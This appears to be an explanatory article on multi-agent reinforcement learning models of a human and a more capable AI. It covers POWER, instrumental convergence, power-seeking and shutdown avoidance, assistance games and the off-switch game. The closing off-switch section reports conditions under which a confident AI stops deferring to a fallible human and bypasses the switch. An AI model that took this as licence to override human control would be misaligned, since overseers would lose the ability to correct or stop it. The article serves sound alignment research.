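# Cooperation and competition between a human and a more capable AI agent in multi-agent reinforcement learning

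## How reinforcement learning represents a human and a stronger AI

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, and each agent's score depends on what the others do. Researchers use it to build game-playing programs and to control teams of robots. Some also use it to study when a person and a more capable AI system, each with its own goals, will work together and when they will get in each other's way.

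In such a study, one agent represents the person and another represents the AI system. Both are drastic simplifications, but they let the researcher set the two agents' goals exactly, vary how well those goals match, and calculate what follows. The results depend heavily on the researcher's choices about what the agents can do, what earns them reward, and in what sense the AI is stronger.

### The Markov game

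The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, transition probabilities, a reward function for each agent and a number of steps. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as the positions of two robots on a grid. At each step, the agents choose their actions simultaneously. The current state and the combination of actions determine how likely each next state is, and each agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions, not on how the game reached that state. With one agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning.

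An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of taking each available action. To judge a policy one has to add up all the rewards that follow from it, and the usual method is to discount them. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of state *s* to agent *i* is then

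V_i(s) = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

where r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step *t* and E is the average over chance events in the environment and random choices in the policies. This discounted sum is the agent's utility. Chen and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The discounted form appears in Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, who model a person and an AI as two players. In both versions each agent's utility depends on everybody's policy, so the human agent cannot work out how well it will do without some assumption about the AI agent.

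The action with the higher immediate reward can yield lower utility over time. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a small economy of two people and an AI agent. A person with one unit of wealth can spend it on the AI's services, for a reward of 100, or on the other person's, for a reward of 5. Spending also changes who holds the wealth afterwards, and when the discount factor γ is close to 1, there is an equilibrium in which neither person buys from the AI. In a simplified version, a unit paid to the AI never comes back, while a unit paid to the other person comes back every second step. Buying from the AI is then worth 100 in total, and buying from the other person is worth 5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + …, or 5/(1 − γ²), which is more than 100 when γ is above about 0.975.

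If the AI agent's policy is held fixed, the AI becomes part of the human agent's environment, and the problem becomes a single-agent one. A best response is a policy that earns the human agent the most it can get against that AI policy. If each agent's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can leave both agents worse off than they could be, which is the starting point for research on social dilemmas. A game may also have several equilibria with very different payoffs.

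Equilibria are also hard to find. Chen and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for solving two-player games with exactly opposed rewards, but that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general when the rewards can take any form. Partly for this reason, some researchers who model humans and AI don't search for an equilibrium. They train one agent, freeze its policy, and train the other to best-respond to it. This gives a definite answer with little computation, but the researchers have to decide in advance which agent adapts to the other.

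### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The definition of a Markov game allows any relationship between the agents' reward functions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) sorts these relationships into three settings. In the cooperative setting, all agents receive a common reward. In the competitive setting, their rewards sum to zero, so one agent can gain only if another loses. The mixed-motive setting covers everything else, and its agents have individual rewards that give them some reasons to cooperate and some to compete.

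*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game maximises the worst-case long-term reward. A human agent that plays such a policy is therefore guaranteed a minimum utility, however capable the AI agent is. Equilibrium policies in mixed-motive games do not in general provide this guarantee, because they may rely on the other agent playing its own equilibrium policy.

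A mixed-motive setting is the natural way to model a person and an AI system, since few people expect an AI's goals to match a human's perfectly or oppose them exactly. Researchers can move between those extremes by adjusting the reward correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the two reward functions agree. At a correlation of zero, the AI may still pursue its goals with full force, but those goals have no connection to the person's.

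A researcher can write the two agents' reward functions by hand, or draw many pairs at random and average over them, as studies of POWER do (POWER measures how much value an agent can expect from a state across many possible goals). In an assistance game, both agents share the human's reward function, but only the human knows it at the start. Payments can also link the agents' rewards. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) adds a principal to a Markov game. This extra player has its own reward function and offers the other agents payments that depend on the reward they collect. An agent can reject the contract, which ends the game. The payments change the agents' incentives but leave their underlying goals the same.

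The two players can value the same table of payoffs differently. Waldner and colleagues model the AI agent as maximising expected utility and the human agent as following prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more sharply. With typical parameters, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A fair coin toss to win or lose ten points therefore has zero value for the AI agent and negative value for the human agent.

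### What "more capable" can mean

A Markov game has no parameter for intelligence. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways agents in the same game can differ: what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the environment, what earns them reward, and what policy they follow. A difference in any of these does not necessarily make one agent more capable than the other. To make the AI agent stronger, a modeller has to give it a specific advantage, and the literature offers several.

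One way to represent the difference in capability is through learning speed. In the extreme case, the human agent finishes learning before the AI agent begins, so the AI can fit its policy to the human's and the human can't adapt in return. A milder form gives the agents different learning rates. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulates agents that meet repeatedly and adjust how readily they return cooperation and how readily they forgive a defection. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When only the learning rates were varied, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. The faster learners became unforgiving early on, while some slower ones stayed cooperative.

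An AI agent may also plan further ahead than the human. Modellers represent this with a discount factor, γ, that is closer to 1. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024) gives each agent its own discount factor and estimates it from the agent's behaviour. Raising γ is closer to changing what the agent cares about than to improving its judgement. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or right for rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a lower γ goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily, while one with a higher γ does so because the later loss offsets too much of the gain.

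A stronger AI agent can also have a larger set of actions than the human agent. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inequalities that come from the actions available to each agent from those that come from rewards. An AI agent that can lock a door the human agent cannot open has more ways to reach its own goals and to block the human's. An extra action can never hurt an agent facing a fixed opponent, since the agent can ignore it, but an opponent that adapts may change its policy just because the action is available, and that change can leave the agent worse off.

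Modellers can let the AI agent move after seeing the human's move. This makes the game a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the human) acts first and a follower (the AI) responds. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) analyses a version in which the follower's policy depends on both the state and the leader's action. The leader can have the better position even though the follower has better information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a leader who commits to a single action earns at most 3, while one who commits to choosing between its two actions with equal probability earns 3.5, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. This advantage depends on the follower observing the commitment.

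Finally, the AI agent may model the human's reasoning more deeply. Economists describe this depth in levels. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a player at level *k*+1 as one who believes that its opponent reasons at level *k*. More depth helps only when that belief is right. A level-3 player prepares for a level-2 opponent, so its move may not suit a level-1 opponent.

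An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program may learn quickly but plan only two steps ahead, or have powerful actions but a crude model of the person it faces. A result about far-sighted AI agents may therefore not hold for fast-learning ones, and the claim that "a more capable AI competes more" can't be tested until someone specifies the capability.

### Three uses of the word "cooperation"

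The words "cooperation" and "competition" are similarly ambiguous. Sometimes they describe the agents' goals, so two agents with similar reward functions count as cooperative and two with opposed reward functions count as competitive, even before either has acted. The words have this meaning in the three reward settings above, and the reward correlation measures how similar or opposed the goals are.

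In other work, "cooperation" and "competition" describe which situations the agents value. Two agents with unrelated goals may both do best from the middle of a room, because everything is within reach from there. If only one can stand there, each will highly value states that are poor for the other, so their preferences over positions conflict even though their goals do not. Whether the agents value the same situations depends on the layout of the environment and what each agent can do in it, as well as on the rewards.

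In everyday use, cooperation and competition describe whether one agent's actions help or harm the other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as agents seeking ways to improve their joint welfare. Demir and colleagues define one set of policies that implement cooperation and a separate set that implement defection.

The relationship between two agents' rewards does not by itself determine whether they help or harm each other. Agents with identical rewards may still harm each other through poor coordination, like two people who block each other in a corridor by stepping to the same side. Agents with partly opposed rewards may keep a bargain because both benefit from it. An AI agent with unrelated goals can also make a person better off by accident. Evidence that two agents value different states is a reason to expect harmful actions,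 but it does not show that any have occurred.

### A worked example

A one-step game with two actions for each agent can show most of this. The numbers are the human agent's rewards.

| | AI goes Left | AI goes Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Human goes Left** | 4 | 1 |
| **Human goes Right** | 2 | 2 |

The human agent learns first, while the AI agent still moves at random. Left earns the human 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5, while Right always earns 2, so the human learns to choose Left. The researcher then freezes that choice and trains the AI agent against it.

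The AI goes Left and the human gets 4 if the two agents share the human's rewards, but the AI goes Right and the human gets 1 if their rewards are exactly opposed. A researcher can model independent goals by drawing the AI's rewards for the two remaining outcomes separately from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to give the AI the higher reward, so the human gets 4 in half of the draws and 1 in the other half. The human's average is 2.5, the same as with the untrained AI, but any single draw leaves the human 1.5 above or below that.

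Freezing the human agent accounts for 1 of the 1.5 in reward that it loses when the AI's rewards are opposed to its own. The human averaged 2.5 beside the untrained AI and gets 1 against the opposed one. If the human could learn again, it would switch to Right and secure 2 whatever the AI did, which would cut the loss to 0.5.

The human's lowest reward in the table is 1, and only a human agent stuck on Left can receive it. With independent goals, a human agent that relearned while the AI's choice stayed fixed would get 4 in half of the draws and 2 in the rest, averaging 3.

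Shared rewards do not guarantee the 4 either. If both agents go Right, each receives 2. The human would drop to 1 by switching to Left, and the AI would gain nothing by switching, because its action makes no difference while the human goes Right. Both going Right is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer the outcome that gives them 4. The AI reaches that outcome here because the human had already settled on Left.

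Different forms of capability can lead to the same behavior in a small game like this example. The AI agent learns last, but an AI that simply watched the human go Left before moving would act the same way. A level-2 reasoner would too, because the randomly moving AI is a level-0 player and the human who best-responds to it is at level 1. A longer planning horizon would not help the AI, since the game ends after one step. If the human instead sees the AI's move first, an AI with opposed rewards can limit the human's reward to 2 but no longer to 1.

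The game has only one state, so researchers can't use it to study which situations the agents value. That requires an environment in which the agents can move around and some positions leave more options open than others.

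## The case that independent goals make the two compete

An AI system can get in a person's way without being hostile to them. Energy, money and freedom of movement help with almost any goal, so two agents with unrelated goals may still seek the same things. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If the idea is right, a person and a capable AI system with unrelated goals will often be rivals.

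In *Instrumental convergence* and two companion posts, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) built a reinforcement learning model to test whether agents with independent goals compete. The posts belong to a series, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, whose central question is whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. Harris and Suo placed a human agent and a stronger AI agent on a small grid, gave them unrelated reward functions, and calculated the reward each could expect from every position. Positions that were good for the AI agent tended to be bad for the human agent.

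### How to measure the value of a position

To compare positions without knowing an agent's goal, Harris and Suo needed a measure that covers many goals at once. They took it from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues draw many reward functions at random, work out how well an agent could do from a given state under each one, and average the results. They call this average POWER:

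POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is one of the randomly drawn reward functions, V\*(s, γ) is the utility the agent gets from state *s* if it follows the best policy for R, and E is the average over all the draws. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front divides by that sum, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

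Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent stuck forever in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with four it is 4/5, so each new option adds less than the one before.

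An option is worth less if the agent cannot keep it. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay put or visit a second state that it must leave immediately. Its POWER in the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0, the agent cares almost only about the next step, and its POWER is close to 2/3, as if it could stay in either state. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to 7/12, because the agent can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

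Harris and Suo first calculated POWER for a single agent on a gridworld, a board on which the agent can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. On a three-by-three board, POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. An agent in the centre has five choices and can reach any cell within two steps, while an agent in a corner has three choices and may need four steps.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. Suppose everything an agent can do from state B has a counterpart it can do from state A, and A offers something extra. Some reward functions still favour B, such as one that gives reward only at B. But for each of these, swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts produces a reward function that favours A. So among all the rearrangements of a given reward function, at least as many favour A as favour B.

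A similar argument applies to actions. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends on a single screen if a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid the ghost, even if the reward is unrelated to the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions also give such an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

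An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much the agent can earn, while the probability depends only on how often a direction is best. The theorems also apply to optimal policies, which trained programs rarely find in complicated environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later extended the theorems to many other ways of making decisions.

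All of these results concern an agent alone in its environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment, but did not prove it and listed the effect of POWER-seeking on other agents as an open question. Turner's dissertation argues more directly that AI agents with badly specified objectives will compete with humans for resources, since "there are only so many resources to go around."

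### Why the measure breaks down with two agents

The definition of POWER uses the best utility an agent can get from a state. With two agents, that utility depends on what the other agent does. The definition could instead use each agent's utility at a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria. In the two-action game of the previous section, with shared rewards, the equilibrium-based definition gives two values, 4 and 2, and no way to choose between them.

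In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner avoided the problem by taking the other players' strategies as given. They defined a player's power as the highest reward it could earn against those strategies, averaged over its possible goals. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, they found that the players' combined power can exceed that total when they play badly and shrinks towards it as they improve.

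The game of matching pennies shows how a player loses power when the other stops making mistakes it could exploit. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match, while the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first already earns the full point and the second could earn it by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1 and the combined power is 2. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can expect more than half a point whatever it does, so the combined power is 1.

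Stavrianos and Turner suggested that something similar holds more widely, and that in games with several players one player's gain in power tends to be another's loss. In a discussion of the work, Stavrianos added that this "power-scarcity" would give an AI with goals roughly unrelated to human ones a reason to compete with humanity for power. But they had proved the claim only for constant-sum games, where the players are opponents from the start. Two agents with independent goals are not opponents in that sense, so the claim remained a conjecture in the case that matters most for a person and an AI system.

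### Training the AI against a frozen human

Harris and Suo took up that case. They also had to decide which strategies to take as given, and they did so by fixing the order in which the agents learn:

1. They draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human agent and one for the AI agent. Each function assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions.
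2. They give the AI agent a seed policy, under which it picks each available action with equal probability, and compute the human agent's best policy in that environment.
3. They freeze the human agent's policy and compute the AI agent's best response to it.
4. They let the two policies run together and calculate the utility each agent gets from every joint state.
5. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

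The human agent first learns as if it were alone in the environment, while the AI agent moves at random. The AI agent then learns with complete knowledge of how the human agent behaves. Neither step requires a Nash equilibrium.

This design rests on two assumptions about future AI. The first is that a powerful AI will learn far faster than people do, since its computations run at electronic speeds. Harris and Suo argue that people would seem to stand still to a fast enough AI, just as nature seems to stand still to people because they learn so much faster than species evolve. Treating people as fixed is a strong assumption, since they can and do adapt, and Harris has described the model as useful for the extreme case but not for the period before AI systems pull so far ahead.

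The second assumption is that people will have had some influence on the AI's goals before it becomes dominant. The model represents that influence in the joint distribution of the two agents' reward functions. The two functions are identical if the human agent has shaped the AI's goals completely, and drawn independently if it has made no effort to shape them.

The POWER of the human agent and that of the AI agent are then

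POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V_H(s | γ, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V_A(s | γ, π_H) − R_A(s) ]

where π_H is the frozen human policy, π_A is the AI's best response to it, and E is the average over pairs of reward functions. In their main text, Harris and Suo subtract R_A(s) in the formula for the human, but this is a slip, and their appendix has the correct R_H(s). It would not change the results, because both agents' rewards have the same average.

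The formulas for V_A and V_H look alike but measure different things. V_A is the most the AI agent can earn against this particular human. V_H is only what the human agent earns with a policy it learned for a different world, where the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo intend this difference because they want POWER_H to represent how much a person can still achieve after a powerful AI has taken over the environment.

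### Identical rewards

The two-agent experiments use the same three-by-three grid. Each agent can stand on any of the nine cells, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other, so neither can block the other.

Harris and Suo compare what the agents want with what they find useful, using a reward correlation, β, for the first and a POWER correlation, α, for the second. α measures how strongly the agents agree on which joint states give them high POWER. If two people are building a house together, β reflects whether they want the same house, and α reflects whether they value the same stages of construction. Two builders who both want a swimming pool, for example, will both value a large hole in the back garden.

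When the agents have identical reward functions (β = 1), α is also 1. This follows from the set-up, because agents that receive the same rewards at the same moments must get the same utility from every state. The result for which states the human agent prefers is more informative. The human agent has more POWER when it is in the centre than in a corner, as it did when it was alone, but it also has more when the AI agent is in the centre.

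The AI's position matters more to the human than the human's own position. The human's POWER is 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and the human in the top left corner, and 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. The gap is small, but it fits how the agents learned. The human agent learned to act alongside an AI that moves at random, while the AI agent knows exactly what the human will do and can choose its moves accordingly. Since both agents have the same goal, the human does better when the better-informed agent has more freedom to act.

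### Independent rewards

When Harris and Suo drew the two reward functions independently, so that β was 0, the POWER correlation α fell to about −0.5. The human agent still had the most POWER when it stood in the centre, but it now had more when the AI agent was in a corner. Its POWER fell as the AI agent's options grew. The AI agent also had the most POWER in the centre, and the human agent's position had little effect on it.

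The two agents' interests therefore conflict mostly over the AI's position, because the AI gains from its own freedom of movement and the human loses from it. Both agents benefit from being in the centre, but they can share a cell, so this alone causes no conflict. The human's position still matters a good deal, since the human has more POWER when both agents are in the centre than when it is stuck in a corner.

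The human loses reward even though the AI is not trying to harm it and cannot block it. A smaller, one-step version of the model helps to explain why. Suppose each agent can either stay where it is or move to one neighbouring cell, and only the next reward counts. Each of the four possible joint outcomes has its own randomly drawn reward. The human learns beside a randomly moving AI, so it picks the cell with the higher average reward across the AI's two possible positions. The AI knows which cell the human will pick and chooses its own cell accordingly. The expected rewards are as follows.

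| | AI cannot move | AI can stay or move |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's reward, identical goals** | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| **Human's reward, independent goals** | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| **AI's reward, independent goals** | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If the AI cannot move, the human knows the reward in each of its two cells and takes the better one, which averages 2/3. If the AI can move and has unrelated goals, the human does not know where it will end up, so it can only compare the average reward of each option. Averages lie closer to the middle than single rewards do, so the better of two averages is lower, about 0.62. If the AI's goals are identical to the human's, it then picks the better of the two remaining outcomes for both of them, which raises the human's average reward to 0.78.

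The AI has no such uncertainty, because it knows in advance which cell the human will choose and can take the better of two known rewards. It would earn the same 0.67 if the human could not move, which is consistent with the full grid, where the AI is nearly indifferent to the human's position.

In the one-step version, an AI that moved at random between the same two cells would also leave the human with 0.62. The human loses 0.05 because it cannot predict the AI's choice, whether the AI is pursuing a goal or choosing at random. Over many steps, a trained AI behaves differently from a random one because it heads for particular joint states and tries to keep the environment there. The human's frozen policy does not account for this, so the human's loss can differ between the two cases.

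The result also depends on attaching rewards to joint states. If the human agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the AI's position could not affect that reward on a board where the agents pass through each other. If the AI's reward also depended only on its own cell, α would be exactly zero. The negative correlation appears because each agent's reward depends on the whole arrangement of the board, including the part the other controls.

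This is a reasonable way to model a powerful AI system, because people care about the state of the world, and an AI that can change it will affect them even if it never interacts with them directly. For example, a person who wants a quiet valley and an AI that wants to run a data centre there are in conflict over the valley, even if neither cares where the other is. The assumption is less suitable for an AI whose actions have little effect on anything people care about.

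### From conflicting preferences to competition

Harris and Suo call their finding instrumental misalignment-by-default. Two agents are misaligned by default if giving them independent goals (β = 0) makes their POWER correlation negative (α < 0). Harris and Suo conclude that such agents will, on average, compete with each other even though their goals are unrelated.

The case is strong because it assumes little. The agents have no prize to fight over and no resources to take from each other, and neither can block the other's movements. The board is also tiny. If preferences conflict even here, it is natural to expect more conflict in a world with scarce resources and many ways to interfere. Harris and Suo also found negative POWER correlations on a larger maze, including when they stopped the agents from sharing a cell. On the small grid, the two reward functions had to agree partly before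 α rose to zero.

One objection to this case is that a real AI system will have one particular goal, not an average of many. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might be useless for any other purpose and still be extremely powerful in the everyday sense. Harris replies that such a machine would probably go through two phases. It would first gather resources and computing power, as a machine devoted to thumbtacks or pencils would, and then spend them on its own goal. The machines would behave differently only in the second phase. Because a high-POWER state is one that many goals pass through, Harris expects an AI's POWER to rise in the first phase and fall in the second. Conflict with people would come in the first phase, whatever the AI's final goal. Harris presents this as a hypothesis that could be tested by tracking an agent's POWER as it acts.

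The weakest step in the argument is inferring competition from a negative α, which means only that the agents tend to disagree about which states are useful. Neither has necessarily harmed the other. An agent with one specific goal will often ignore a high-POWER state because it has a more direct route to that goal, as in Turner and colleagues' example of the two directions.

Philosophers have since raised a similar objection to instrumental convergence in general. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges arguments that move from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but argues that it may predict little about an agent when nothing is known about its final goals. Instrumental convergence is more informative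 about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Harris and Suo's AI agent comes close to this description because it knows the human's full policy and the human cannot respond.

A correlation over all 81 states can hide conflicts as well as exaggerate them. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them. The friends may benefit from building together, so that α is positive over the whole game. But if one of them mines a block of gold, the other cannot have it, so they can still compete over particular resources when α is positive.

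Harris and Suo tested only a few simple boards. Their general impression is that agents need somewhat similar goals to stay out of each other's way, but they describe this as anecdotal. All their two-agent experiments start from the same randomly moving AI, and they warn that a different seed policy could change the results considerably. To make further checks easier, they released their code as POWERplay, a free Python toolkit that can reproduce the figures in the series and run new experiments with one or two agents.

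The model also assumes perfect information. The AI agent knows everything relevant about the human's policy, and the human agent learns without considering that a trained AI might exist, so neither has to guess what the other wants. One reader of the series asked Harris about two agents that want to build exactly the same house but cannot see each other's goals. Each might gather resources to protect itself in case the other got the house wrong, until the two were fighting over those resources. Harris agreed that the model offers little insight into this case.

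## The case for giving the AI the human's own goal, unknown to it

In Harris and Suo's experiments, the AI agent's freedom of movement helped the human agent when their goals were identical and hurt it when their goals were independent. This suggests giving the AI the human's own goal, but people cannot reliably write their goals down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

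One proposal is to make the human's reward the AI's objective while leaving the AI uncertain about what that reward is. Such an AI gets more reward if it finds out what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. Researchers now call this model an assistance game. Its main advantage is that the cooperative behaviour follows from the objective, so nobody has to program it separately.

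### How the game works

An assistance game is a Markov game with these parts:

⟨ S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

The states S, the action sets A_H and A_A of the human and the AI, the transition probabilities T and the discount factor γ have their usual meanings. Θ is the set of goals the human might have. Each goal θ in Θ is a reward parameter, a number or list of numbers that determines the human's reward function. The prior P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal.

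The game begins with a starting state and a goal θ drawn from P₀. Both agents know P₀, but only the human sees θ. Play then proceeds as in any Markov game, with both agents receiving the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), at each step. They see each other's actions, but the AI does not observe the reward, even though it counts towards the AI's utility.

The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards, averaged over the goals the human might have.

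In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to earn reward for the human, rather than to take over the human's desires. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. If a robot watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted the inferred goal as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it would bring the person coffee.

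Fern and colleagues had developed a similar model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant works out which goal a user is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that model as treating the user as part of the environment. In their own model, the human is a second player who can act differently to make the AI more useful.

### Why the AI learns and the human teaches

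Learning more about θ lets the AI choose better actions, even before it is certain. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a human and a robot preparing a meal when only the human knows the recipe. The robot can respond to each of the human's actions as the meal progresses, and the human wants it to infer the right recipe.

The human's best choice is less obvious, because the most informative action may not have the highest immediate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The AI then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the AI initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

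Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the AI infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the AI makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the AI's.

The human makes this sacrifice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, a total of 92 staples is worth as much as 51 of each item. A human who ignored the AI would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) says this incentive to act informatively is why the model was originally called "cooperative" inverse reinforcement learning.

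Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of the task, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to infer which areas were valuable. The robot then moved on its own. A human that only maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human that gave up some reward to inform the robot visited several valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after these instructive demonstrations. It did best when its model of the human allowed for some mistakes, but not too many.

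Finding the best pair of policies is easier here than in most cooperative games with private information. The only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The AI needs to remember only the current state and its current beliefs about θ, not the full history of play. The reduced problem can still be very hard to solve, and the reduction assumes the two agents can coordinate their policies in advance.

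### The off-switch game

Most goals give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the human's goal removes that incentive. In the paper's model, the AI is considering an action whose value to the human it does not know. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

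Suppose an AI can take an action that is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as switching off. If the AI waits for the decision of a human who never makes mistakes, the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A human who decides correctly 80% of the time would allow the good action with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.72. The second column of figures gives the values when the AI is more confident that the action is good.

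| AI's choice | 60% chance the action is good | 95% chance the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | 0 | 1.75 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait for a faultless human** | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| **Wait for a human who is right 80% of the time** | 0.72 | 1.49 |

When the AI is 95% confident that its action is good, it should still defer to a human who is never wrong, but not to one who is right 80% of the time. The fallible human would prevent an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.12 by stopping bad actions, and cause an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.38 by stopping good ones. With these payoffs, the AI stops deferring to this human once its confidence passes 6/7, or about 86%. At 95% confidence, it would defer only to a human who was right at least 93% of the time.

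Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result: if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse for the AI than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. An AI that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from the human, so it does worse by waiting if the human might choose wrongly.

Deference also requires the human's choice to depend on whether the action is good. A switch that lightning triggers at random tells the AI nothing, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch exposed. When the AI's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

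Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the decision depends on U. C is the event that the human overrides the AI's best guess. The second term is the AI's expected loss if the human overrode it at random. The AI does better by waiting when it is uncertain enough, and the human responsive enough, to outweigh that loss.

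The fixed error rate of 20% is also a simplification, because the human in their model makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who judges a gain of 2 correctly 80% of the time judges a loss of 3 correctly about 89% of the time. Using these rates raises the value of waiting from 0.72 to 0.83 in the first column, but only from 1.49 to 1.50 in the second. The AI still acts alone when it is 95% confident.

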